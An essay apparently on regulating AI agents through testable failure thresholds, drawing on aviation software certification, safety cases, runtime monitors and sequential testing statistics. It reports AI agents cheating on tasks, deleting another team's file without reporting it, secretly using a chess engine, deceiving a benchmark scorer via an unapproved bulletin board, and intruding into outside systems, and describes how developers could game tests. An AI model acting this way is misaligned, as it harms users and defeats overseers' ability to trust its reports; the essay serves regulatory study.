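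Once there is a good simple channel, further testing of the complex one achieves little, and the effort should go into looking for shared causes of failure. The limit also means that this pair could never meet a requirement of one in 10 million, however good each channel was. An operator who needs to meet that requirement must persuade the regulator that the two systems have so little in common that the limit shouldn't apply across them.

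### What good practice is evidence of

Littlewood and Strigini argued that aviation rules require a very low failure probability, that nobody can show the software achieves it, and that regulators therefore certify it by some other method that isn't sufficient. They accepted that good practice is a reasonable way to get good software, but objected that following it doesn't guarantee any particular failure rate and that the industry has collected little evidence of how well the practices work. Nobody records, for instance, how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what reliability someone may claim for a system because it was built with the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL).

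Daniels and Tudor answer with the safety record. By 2022, more than 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and in nearly 30 years no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, failed to meet its requirements.

This is impressive, but it doesn't quite reach the target. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. If each jet flies 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of that size would need about 37 years, and the fleet was smaller for most of the period. The total also combines many programs, so it measures how well the practices work on average. A new program from a new supplier could be much worse.

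What counts as a failure matters even more. Daniels and Tudor count only software that departed from its requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software waited for weight on both main wheels before deploying the spoilers and reverse thrust, as its requirements specified. The software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, also followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. A regulator who counted harm would include these accidents, and the record would no longer be clean.

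Daniels and Tudor acknowledge these accidents and conclude that requirements are the weakest part of the process. They want developers to write requirements in mathematical form and prove that the software meets them. In a trial on car software with 48 planted errors, human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48. The tool that used mathematical proof was 60 to 80 percent faster and found a 49th error that nobody had planted. Tudor's company makes that tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

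Littlewood and Strigini describe respected engineers who reject failure probabilities for software altogether. They think the probability of failure from design faults is impossible to estimate, and that demanding an estimate wastes money and invites self-deception. These engineers mostly want stricter practices, but other people use the same difficulty to defend the existing ones. Littlewood and Strigini reply that any argument about which practices are better is an argument about which would lead to fewer accidents, and so about frequencies, whether or not anyone writes down a number. They seem to be right about this. If the evidence can't show that software meets the required failure rate, they would have regulators say so and decide openly whether to accept the larger risk.

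### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers can choose their own methods, but they must show why those methods support their claims.

A safety case for the robotaxi that refuses flooded roads might include the claim that it fails at most once in 50,000 trips, even in a wet year. That claim would depend on four others: that the car recognises 95 percent of flooded roads, that refusing a trip causes no new danger, that floods become no more than ten times as common as they were in the test, and that the software hasn't changed since. Each needs its own evidence. Test results could support the first, but the third needs weather records.

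The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended this approach for critical software in general. Developers should state exactly which properties they claim, preferably with numbers, and which assumptions about the surroundings those claims depend on. Reviewing the case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. If safety depends on people behaving in a certain way, the case should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. A company that relies on a human overseer to catch an agent's mistakes would therefore have to show how many the overseer catches.

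The Council also warned that good development processes don't correlate strongly enough with good software to be sufficient evidence of it. If a developer can't produce sufficient evidence at a reasonable cost, it may have to remove functions from the system or not build it.

Adding material to a safety case is easier than strengthening it. If the case depends on ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. The developer usually writes the case and so has a reason to leave out a claim that would fail. A reviewer therefore has to look for missing claims as well as check the ones included.

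### Where conventional methods fail for networks

Code coverage, like traceability, fails for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that almost every part of a network helps process every input, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. The tests that caught the wrong "or" would not show whether a network recognises a pedestrian.

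Aviation's safety record doesn't give much support for certifying learned policies either. It shows that conventional developers are good at making code match its requirements, a step networks don't have. The accidents came mostly from bad requirements, and a general-purpose agent often has no complete requirements to examine.

Proof can still work for small networks and narrow properties. Cofer (2023) describes an analysis of a Boeing network for avoiding collisions. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction and dangerously close (within 2,750 metres). It also found a case, which ordinary testing could easily have missed, in which the aircraft didn't turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. But someone first had to express "turns away" as a mathematical property of the network's inputs and outputs, and nobody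 knows how to do that for "doesn't mislead the customer".

For other networks, the new aviation guidance replaces the tracing of requirements through code with a process called learning assurance. Developers must document where the training data came from, show that it covers the conditions of use, keep separate data for testing, and record how they produced each version of the network. They must also check that the network performs as well after they move it to the aircraft's smaller computer. One objective requires a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. This raises the measurement problem again, and EASA has sponsored research into how developers could meet the objective in practice.

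Regulators have so far kept learned components away from the most critical jobs. EASA will initially exclude them from levels A and B, and will accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples. A developer can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown that ordinary assurance methods are compatible with learning up to level C for a few applications, but that those methods are insufficient above that level.

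Level C is also about the strictest level that direct testing can verify. Its target is one failure in 100,000 hours, and showing that software meets it takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. Running 100 copies continuously would take about four months. Level B requires 100 times as many hours. Regulators don't give this limit on testing as their reason, though it would be a good one.

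### The new standards

By autumn 2026, Europe still had no final aviation rules for machine learning. EASA says its first proposal, published in November 2025, would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

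In June, EASA released draft guidance that for the first time covers reinforcement learning, the reward-based method that Xiong and colleagues used to train their driving policy. EASA (2026) says the draft also considers operations in which the human user may not be present. The draft is for discussion, and developers can't yet use it to get a flight control policy approved. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA added that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself and that the person's role has to be workable.

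The American body SAE and the European body EUROCAE are jointly writing the detailed engineering standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It sets out how to develop and check a learned component so that it fits into the existing processes for aircraft systems and software. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* has since listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

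This committee has continued the old argument about good practice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the standard emphasises how developers produce a network over how the finished network behaves. The FAA expects applicants to specify measurable properties, such as the expected error and how far the output moves when the input changes slightly, and then show that the installed network has them. This approach is more useful to a regulator that wants a testable rule. A record of the training data can help explain a failure afterwards, but two networks with equally good records may fail at very different rates.

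ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification for learned components in road vehicles, a step short of a full international standard. It supplements two older standards, one on faults in a car's electronics and one on dangers that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when glare blinds a camera. Manufacturers following it derive safety requirements for the learned component, manage the data over the component's life, and build an argument, much like a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't set one failure rate that every learned component has to meet, so a regulator would still need to choose one.

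### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

The clearest example of a learned component on its way through certification is a small Collins Aerospace neural network with a modest task, suggesting the best altitude for an aircraft to cruise at. Conventional software could already do this, but it took much more computation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with the rules. The agreement settles how to certify the network but does not approve a particular product.

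Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its suggestion. The company described the network's design, the conditions it would work in, its training data and its test results. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Collins engineer Kyle Ford as saying that the purpose was to try out the certification process and that it took more than a year of work with the FAA.

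Unlike most learned policies, the network also does a calculation for which a conventional method exists. Engineers should therefore be able to compare the two on as many inputs as they like, without having a person judge each answer. There is no comparable formula for recognising pedestrians, for example.

Ford emphasised that the network doesn't change after training and always gives the same output for the same input. Another engineer at the same event said the challenge was "proving predictability" rather than performance. But Ford was describing only low dispersion. The danger is limited because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion.

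No separate software appears to check the Collins network, so its safety depends partly on the pilot noticing a bad suggestion. Designers of more ambitious systems want an automatic check. Joby Aviation, an air-taxi developer, uses machine learning in its self-flying system to navigate without GPS, detect obstacles and recognise terrain. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby said at the same event that such networks should run inside layers of hardware and software that detect a fault, warn the pilot and switch to a safe mode. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* examined a similar arrangement, in which conventional tracking software and a monitor surround a network that detects other aircraft.

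### When a simple checker is enough

In a simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system, and a simple monitor switches control to a simple backup when it detects a problem. Like the similar design that Littlewood and Rushby analysed, it needs a safe state and a way to recognise that the complex controller is about to cause harm. The aerospace research group AVSI has asked whether such monitors can work for every use of machine learning, including very complex ones, and under what conditions they can't.

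A parked car is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. Recognising danger is often even harder than finding a safe fallback. If a network commands too steep a turn, a monitor with a few lines of code can compare the command with a fixed limit. If the network fails to detect a dog on the taxiway, its output looks the same as it would on an empty taxiway, and only a second sensor could reveal the mistake. The monitor then has to recognise obstacles too, and may no longer be simple.

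The harm that some agents can do is easier to limit than the harm an aircraft can do. Suppose an airline's agent can issue refunds only through a short conventional program that limits each refund to $200 and each day's total to $5,000. The program is short enough that engineers could test it or even prove it correct. The agent may still pay the wrong customers, but if the program works and the agent can't bypass it, the airline can lose at most $5,000 a day in refunds, however badly anyone has measured the agent's failure rate.

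The method works less well as the agent's job gets broader. A coding agent that can write and run any program has many ways to destroy a file, and a check that blocks the usual delete command won't stop it from overwriting the contents. The check has to control access to the file itself, but if the agent must edit the file to do its job, no simple rule separates good edits from destructive ones.

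## Designing a threshold that can be tested and enforced

A regulator can cap the refunds an agent issues because a short program can enforce the cap. For most bad behaviour no such program exists, so the regulator has to test the agent and choose a pass mark. Whatever the pass mark, some bad systems will pass by luck and some good ones will fail.

### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose a regulator wants to keep out agents that do something forbidden in 1 percent of runs or more. The simplest rule runs each agent 300 times and passes it if nothing goes wrong. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent passes with probability

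0.99^300 = 0.049

or about 5 percent. An agent with a rate of 0.1 percent is ten times better than the limit, but it passes with probability 0.999^300, which is 0.74. The rule rejects it 26 percent of the time.

Running more tests and allowing a failure or two helps the better agent without helping the worse one:

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance that a 1% agent passes | Chance that a 0.1% agent fails |
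|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% | 26% |
| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 8% |
| 628 | 2 | 5.0% | 3% |

If each run is a day-long task costing $100, going from 300 runs to 628 adds about $33,000. Most developers would pay that to avoid a one-in-four chance of having a good product rejected.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A sequential test checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is clear. Abraham Wald worked out the theory during the Second World War, for inspecting munitions. The inspector tracks how much better the results fit a rate of 0.1 percent than a rate of 1 percent. After s clean runs and f failures, that ratio is

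L = (0.999/0.99)^s × (0.001/0.01)^f

Each clean run raises L by about 0.9 percent, and each failed run divides it by ten. The agent passes the test when L reaches 20 and fails when L drops to 1/20. With no failed runs, it passes after 332 runs. With one, it needs 586 clean runs to pass. It fails the test at its second failed run if it has had 177 or fewer clean runs by then.

An agent with a 1 percent failure rate has at most a one in 20 chance of ever producing results that favour the 0.1 percent rate by 20 to 1, so the error rates stay below 5 percent even though the inspector checks the results after every run. On average, the test takes about 420 runs for an agent with a 0.1 percent failure rate and about 250 for one with a 1 percent rate. The fixed test takes 628 runs unless a third failure ends it early. Agents between the two rates take longest, around 550 runs on average and sometimes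 far more, so the rule also needs a maximum number of runs.

Stopping early without this correction invalidates the test. If a developer can keep running an agent until it completes 300 clean runs in a row, even an unreliable agent will eventually pass. An agent that fails 1 percent of its runs would need about 1,900 runs on average, which might take an afternoon if the tasks are short.

### Repeat attempts and secret prompts

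Resubmission does the same damage more slowly. With ten fresh attempts at the 300-run test, the 1 percent agent's chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.049)^10 = 0.40

Forbidding second attempts would permanently exclude a quarter of the agents that are ten times better than the limit. A fairer rule would allow more attempts but make each one harder to pass. An agent at the 1 percent limit would have a 2.5 percent chance of passing the first attempt, half that on the second, and so on, which keeps its total chance of passing below 5 percent. With no failures allowed, the first attempt takes 368 runs, the second 437 and the third 505, and each later attempt takes about 69 more than the one before. A 0.1 percent agent then has a 96 percent chance of passing within three attempts.

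All these figures assume that each test uses fresh prompts. Suppose an agent always fails on one prompt in 100 and never on the others. A 300-prompt test will include about three of the bad prompts. If the developer learns which ones they were, fixes only those and takes the same test again, the agent is certain to pass, even though its failure rate in use is still close to 1 percent.

Keeping the test prompts secret prevents this only if they stay secret after the test. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record the prompts the regulator sends, so each one is safe to use only once. The regulator therefore needs either a large supply of new prompts or a copy of the model to run on its own machines.

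The pass mark and the failure criterion should be public. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but decided not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Some of the framework may be too dangerous to publish, but developers can't design a system to meet a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator applied it evenly.

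### Cheating rates in December 2026

Some kinds of bad behaviour are now common enough to measure with a few hundred runs. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task. The cheating test covers 20 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

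| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A rule meant to pass agents that cheat 0.8 percent of the time and fail those that cheat 4.1 percent of the time would require 221 independent runs and allow up to four cheats. The worse agent would pass 5 percent of the time, and the better one would fail 3 percent of the time. Showing that one model cheats less than another takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a gap this size at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about 460 runs of each model.

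Independent runs are hard to get because repeats of one scenario tend to end the same way. Opus 5.5's confidence interval goes from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. If the results of repeats have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction for families of similar prompts makes 25 scenarios equivalent to at most 250 independent runs, however often the tester repeats them. Getting the equivalent of 221 independent runs would take about 1,700 runs with 25 scenarios, but only 310 with 62 scenarios run five times each. A regulator should therefore spend its money on writing more scenarios.

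The tracker's figure is also an average over scenarios, not a failure rate in use. A model that cheats every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the rest would score 4 percent. Its rate of cheating on a customer's tasks would depend on how often those tasks resembled that one scenario.

The rate can change a lot with the wording of the task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that it was being tested on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games without disclosing it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required Astra to rely on its own thinking, it used the engine in none of five games. Five games are too few to show that the rate is zero (the upper bound is 45 percent), but the change is far too big to be luck. Whether Astra cheated in the first 20 games depends on what "your ability" reasonably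 means for a model trained to use tools.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. The strictest prompt reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when warned. Earlier audits had suggested that the problem was minor, including one by NIST that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from the same benchmark. A legal limit of, say, 5 percent would therefore mean little unless the rule also fixed the prompt and the method of checking.

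Checking still mostly depends on a fallible judge. UK AISI estimated how much cheating its automated judge missed by comparing the judge's results with cheating that people had identified by hand. If a judge catches 80 percent of cheating, a measured rate of 4.1 percent means the true rate is about 5.1 percent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the judge by planting opportunities to cheat that a program can detect when an agent takes them. This gives an inspector a more reliable count, but only of the kinds of cheating its designers planted.

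### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI has already stopped a release because of how a model behaved. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

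This is good evidence that behavioural tests can change a decision with a lot of money at stake. The reported explanation only compares the model with earlier ones and gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether the same standard would have stopped a competitor's model. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thinks OpenAI decided correctly but that no company should be making such decisions. Every company has a financial reason to have the best model on the market, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic.

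A company can also change its own rules. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The company was already rewriting that framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The new version may well be stricter, but a regulator couldn't enforce a threshold as law if the company could revise it as a model approached it.

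The timing of a threshold also matters, because a law that required a test only before public release would not cover a developer's internal use of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment tests and close monitoring for models that its staff use, as well as safeguards for public release. The July attack on the AI company Hugging Face came from internal use. According to Faisal's account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer.

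### Four designs

A legislature that wanted to replace company policy with law could choose among four main kinds of rule.

| Design | What the inspector checks | Known error rates | How a dangerous system could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on a measured failure rate | Failures in a set number of runs | Yes, for test conditions | It behaves differently in use, or fails too rarely to appear |
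| Forecasting test | How well the developer predicts results | Yes, but they concern the forecaster | It does harm that its developer predicts correctly |
| Required safety case | An argument and its evidence | No | The reviewer overlooks a missing claim |
| Compute threshold | Records of training | Yes, and they are small | It falls below the line, or the line triggers only paperwork |

The ceiling is the only one of the four that directly limits how often something bad happens. It needs a list of failures, and it is practical down to rates of perhaps one in 10,000 for long tasks and one in a million for short ones. For lower rates, a regulator needs a safety case, which is an argument for why the failure can't happen or can't do much damage if it does.

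Safety cases for frontier models barely exist yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A regulator that required a safety case today could check that the document existed and that its claims had evidence, but couldn't tell how often such documents turn out to be wrong.

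Training compute is much easier to check, because two inspectors with the same records should get the same answer. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that the total equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, and another trillion tokens would put it over.

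But whether a model crosses a compute threshold has little to do with how it behaves. OpenAI said it would keep building versions of GPT-6 from the base model it had used for GPT-6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra is one of them, the model OpenAI shelved and the model with the lowest cheating rate on the tracker share most of their training compute, so no compute threshold could sensibly separate them.

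In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) objects to the EU's version on legal grounds, arguing that "systemic risk" stands in for uncertainty about what these models will do and doesn't describe any particular danger. The Act sorts models into those that pose systemic risk and those that don't, whereas it sorts other AI systems into several tiers. A model can also enter the category by matching or exceeding the most advanced models, a standard that shifts as those models improve. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that its "specific characteristics" should exempt it, and the Commission can amend the thresholds. Carey concludes that the law reproduces the uncertainty it was meant to reduce and leaves companies to decide much of what the risk is.

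That is a strong criticism of using compute to judge a model, but a weaker one of using it to decide which models must take the behavioural test. Nobody wants to run 628 tests on every student project, and a compute threshold can exempt small models, provided the law then sets a pass mark for the models that are tested.

### Putting a number on the risk

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. At each successive threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the company wants to use perplexity and other tests to help determine when a model has reached a threshold. The first safety check would assess how well people can monitor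 the model. OpenAI did not specify the numerical threshold or how to pass the check.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of an N-token text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ))

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity doesn't measure how well people can predict what the model will do.

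How well a model predicts ordinary text is attractive as a legal measure because testing it takes little compute, is repeatable and needs no judge. The regulator would have to fix the text, since some text is easier to predict, and correct for the way each model divides words into tokens. Gaming is harder to prevent. In most tests a developer wants a good score, and keeping the text secret stops it from cheating. Here a developer might want a bad score in order to stay under the threshold, and secrecy doesn't prevent that, because the developer can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text in general without making it worse at hacking.

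Perplexity also measures capability, and inferring risk from capability is guesswork. Limiting risk directly, as Levy and Perl propose by having a public authority set an acceptable failure probability, would avoid that guesswork, but nobody can verify compliance with such a limit for the worst outcomes. If a developer estimated one catastrophe in a billion tasks and a critic estimated one in 10,000, no affordable test would show who was right.

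Severity determines how much of this problem a regulator faces. The number should come from the harm people are willing to accept in a year, divided by how often they will use the system. Take an agent that does a million day-long tasks a year, at $100 a test run. The tolerable numbers here are only illustrations, since choosing them is a political decision:

| Failure | Tolerable number | Limit per task | Clean runs needed | Cost of testing |
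|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false progress report that someone later corrects | 10,000 a year | 1 in 100 | 300 | $30,000 |
| Deleting another customer's data | 100 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3 million |
| An attack that kills people | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $300 billion |

The first limit is easy to enforce, and the second is feasible for a large company. The third isn't testable, so a law that only set that limit would either ban the agent or encourage someone to fabricate the evidence. The regulator instead has to restrict what the agent can reach and ask for a safety case showing that the restrictions hold.

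A single limit on "cheating" would combine these rows, since the word covers both the deleted cache file and the attack on Hugging Face. The mixture also changes as models improve. AISI warns, according to The Decoder, that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stays constant. If the average incident becomes ten times as harmful, the limit has to fall tenfold to keep the overall harm unchanged, and the test needs ten times as many runs.

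### Who has to prove it

If the limit is again 1 percent and an agent fails once in 300 runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.6 percent, so the developer can't show that the agent meets the limit. The regulator can't show that the agent breaks the limit either, because that would take at least seven failures in 300 runs. With one to six failures, whichever side has the burden of proof can't meet it and loses the case.

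Putting the burden of proof on the regulator therefore favors bad systems. An agent with a failure rate of 2 percent, twice the limit, would escape removal about 60 percent of the time. It also discourages testing, because an untested agent stays on the market. If the developer has the burden, an untested agent stays off the market, and the developer has a reason to pay for more runs.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment as severe as that behind its models' intrusions into outside systems. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says that identifying the most concerning behaviours before release remains difficult. If a developer with full access can miss something this serious, finding no problem shouldn't count as proof that none exists. A regulator with less access will find it even harder to prove that such a problem exists.

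The burden of proving safety falls hardest on small companies and makers of harmless products. A reasonable rule would require developers to prove safety only where a failure could be serious. Where the worst outcome is minor, such as a wrong answer about opening hours, the regulator would have to prove a breach.

### After an update

A certificate should list the weights, standing instructions and tools that the inspector tested, because it doesn't cover a changed version. Developers change these often, so they may need a new test many times a year, and each test can wrongly pass or fail a policy.

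Suppose a company updates its agent every two weeks. Nine updates in ten leave the failure rate at 0.1 percent, and the tenth raises it to 1 percent. Under the 300-run rule with no failures allowed, the regulator blocks about six good updates a year, and there is a 12 percent chance each year that a bad one gets through. With 628 runs and two failures allowed, the chance of missing a bad update stays the same, but the regulator blocks a good one only about once every 20 months. Testing every version this way would cost about $1.6 million a year for day-long tasks. OpenAI could afford that, but it would put a start-up out of business.

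If an update is too urgent to wait for 628 runs, such as one that closes a security hole, the regulator could allow it provisionally and finish the test while people use it. The sequential test suits this because the inspector can keep counting after release and suspend the certificate if the results favour the higher rate by 20 to 1. This requires continuous monitoring. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing.

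### Should unpredictability trigger the law?

The best argument for a rule about unpredictability is that a ceiling covers only the failures somebody has listed. Before July 2026, a list of forbidden behaviour might easily have left out 1,200 agents setting up a bulletin board. Anyone who had predicted how those agents would behave would have been badly wrong, so a rule about unpredictability would have applied even if nobody had thought of bulletin boards.

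Turner's *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* argues that the length of a fixed pause, such as a 30-year cap on training compute, would be arbitrary. A forecasting test would instead let development resume once people had learned to predict the models. Turner also wanted developers to pass the test at regular checkpoints during training, so that they wouldn't unknowingly build a dangerous model. Turner has since withdrawn support for the proposal, but both ideas could be used with other tests.

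The argument against is that a developer can't tell from the word "unpredictable" what it may not do. Whether a policy counts as unpredictable depends on the forecaster, as it did for the navigation agents, so the choice of expert panel could determine whether a company is breaking the law. The rule would also ban harmless surprises while permitting harm that everyone expected. A commenter on Turner's post doubted that any official would restrict a major industry based on a test without a clear link to people's safety. The commenter suggested giving an independent team unrestricted access to try to make the model do one specific dangerous thing. Carey's account of "systemic risk" suggests that companies would end up deciding what the vaguer rule means in practice.

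The objections seem decisive against using surprise as grounds for a ban, but surprise could still be a useful reason to test more. Before the 628 runs begin, the developer could state how many failures it expects. If it claims a failure rate of 0.1 percent and is right, there should be two or fewer failures about 97 percent of the time. Six failures would mean that the agent fails the test, and would also show that the developer doesn't understand its product. That is a good reason to demand a larger test next time and to restrict what the agent can reach until then. A developer can't protect itself by forecasting a high number, because that would be admitting that the agent breaks the limit.
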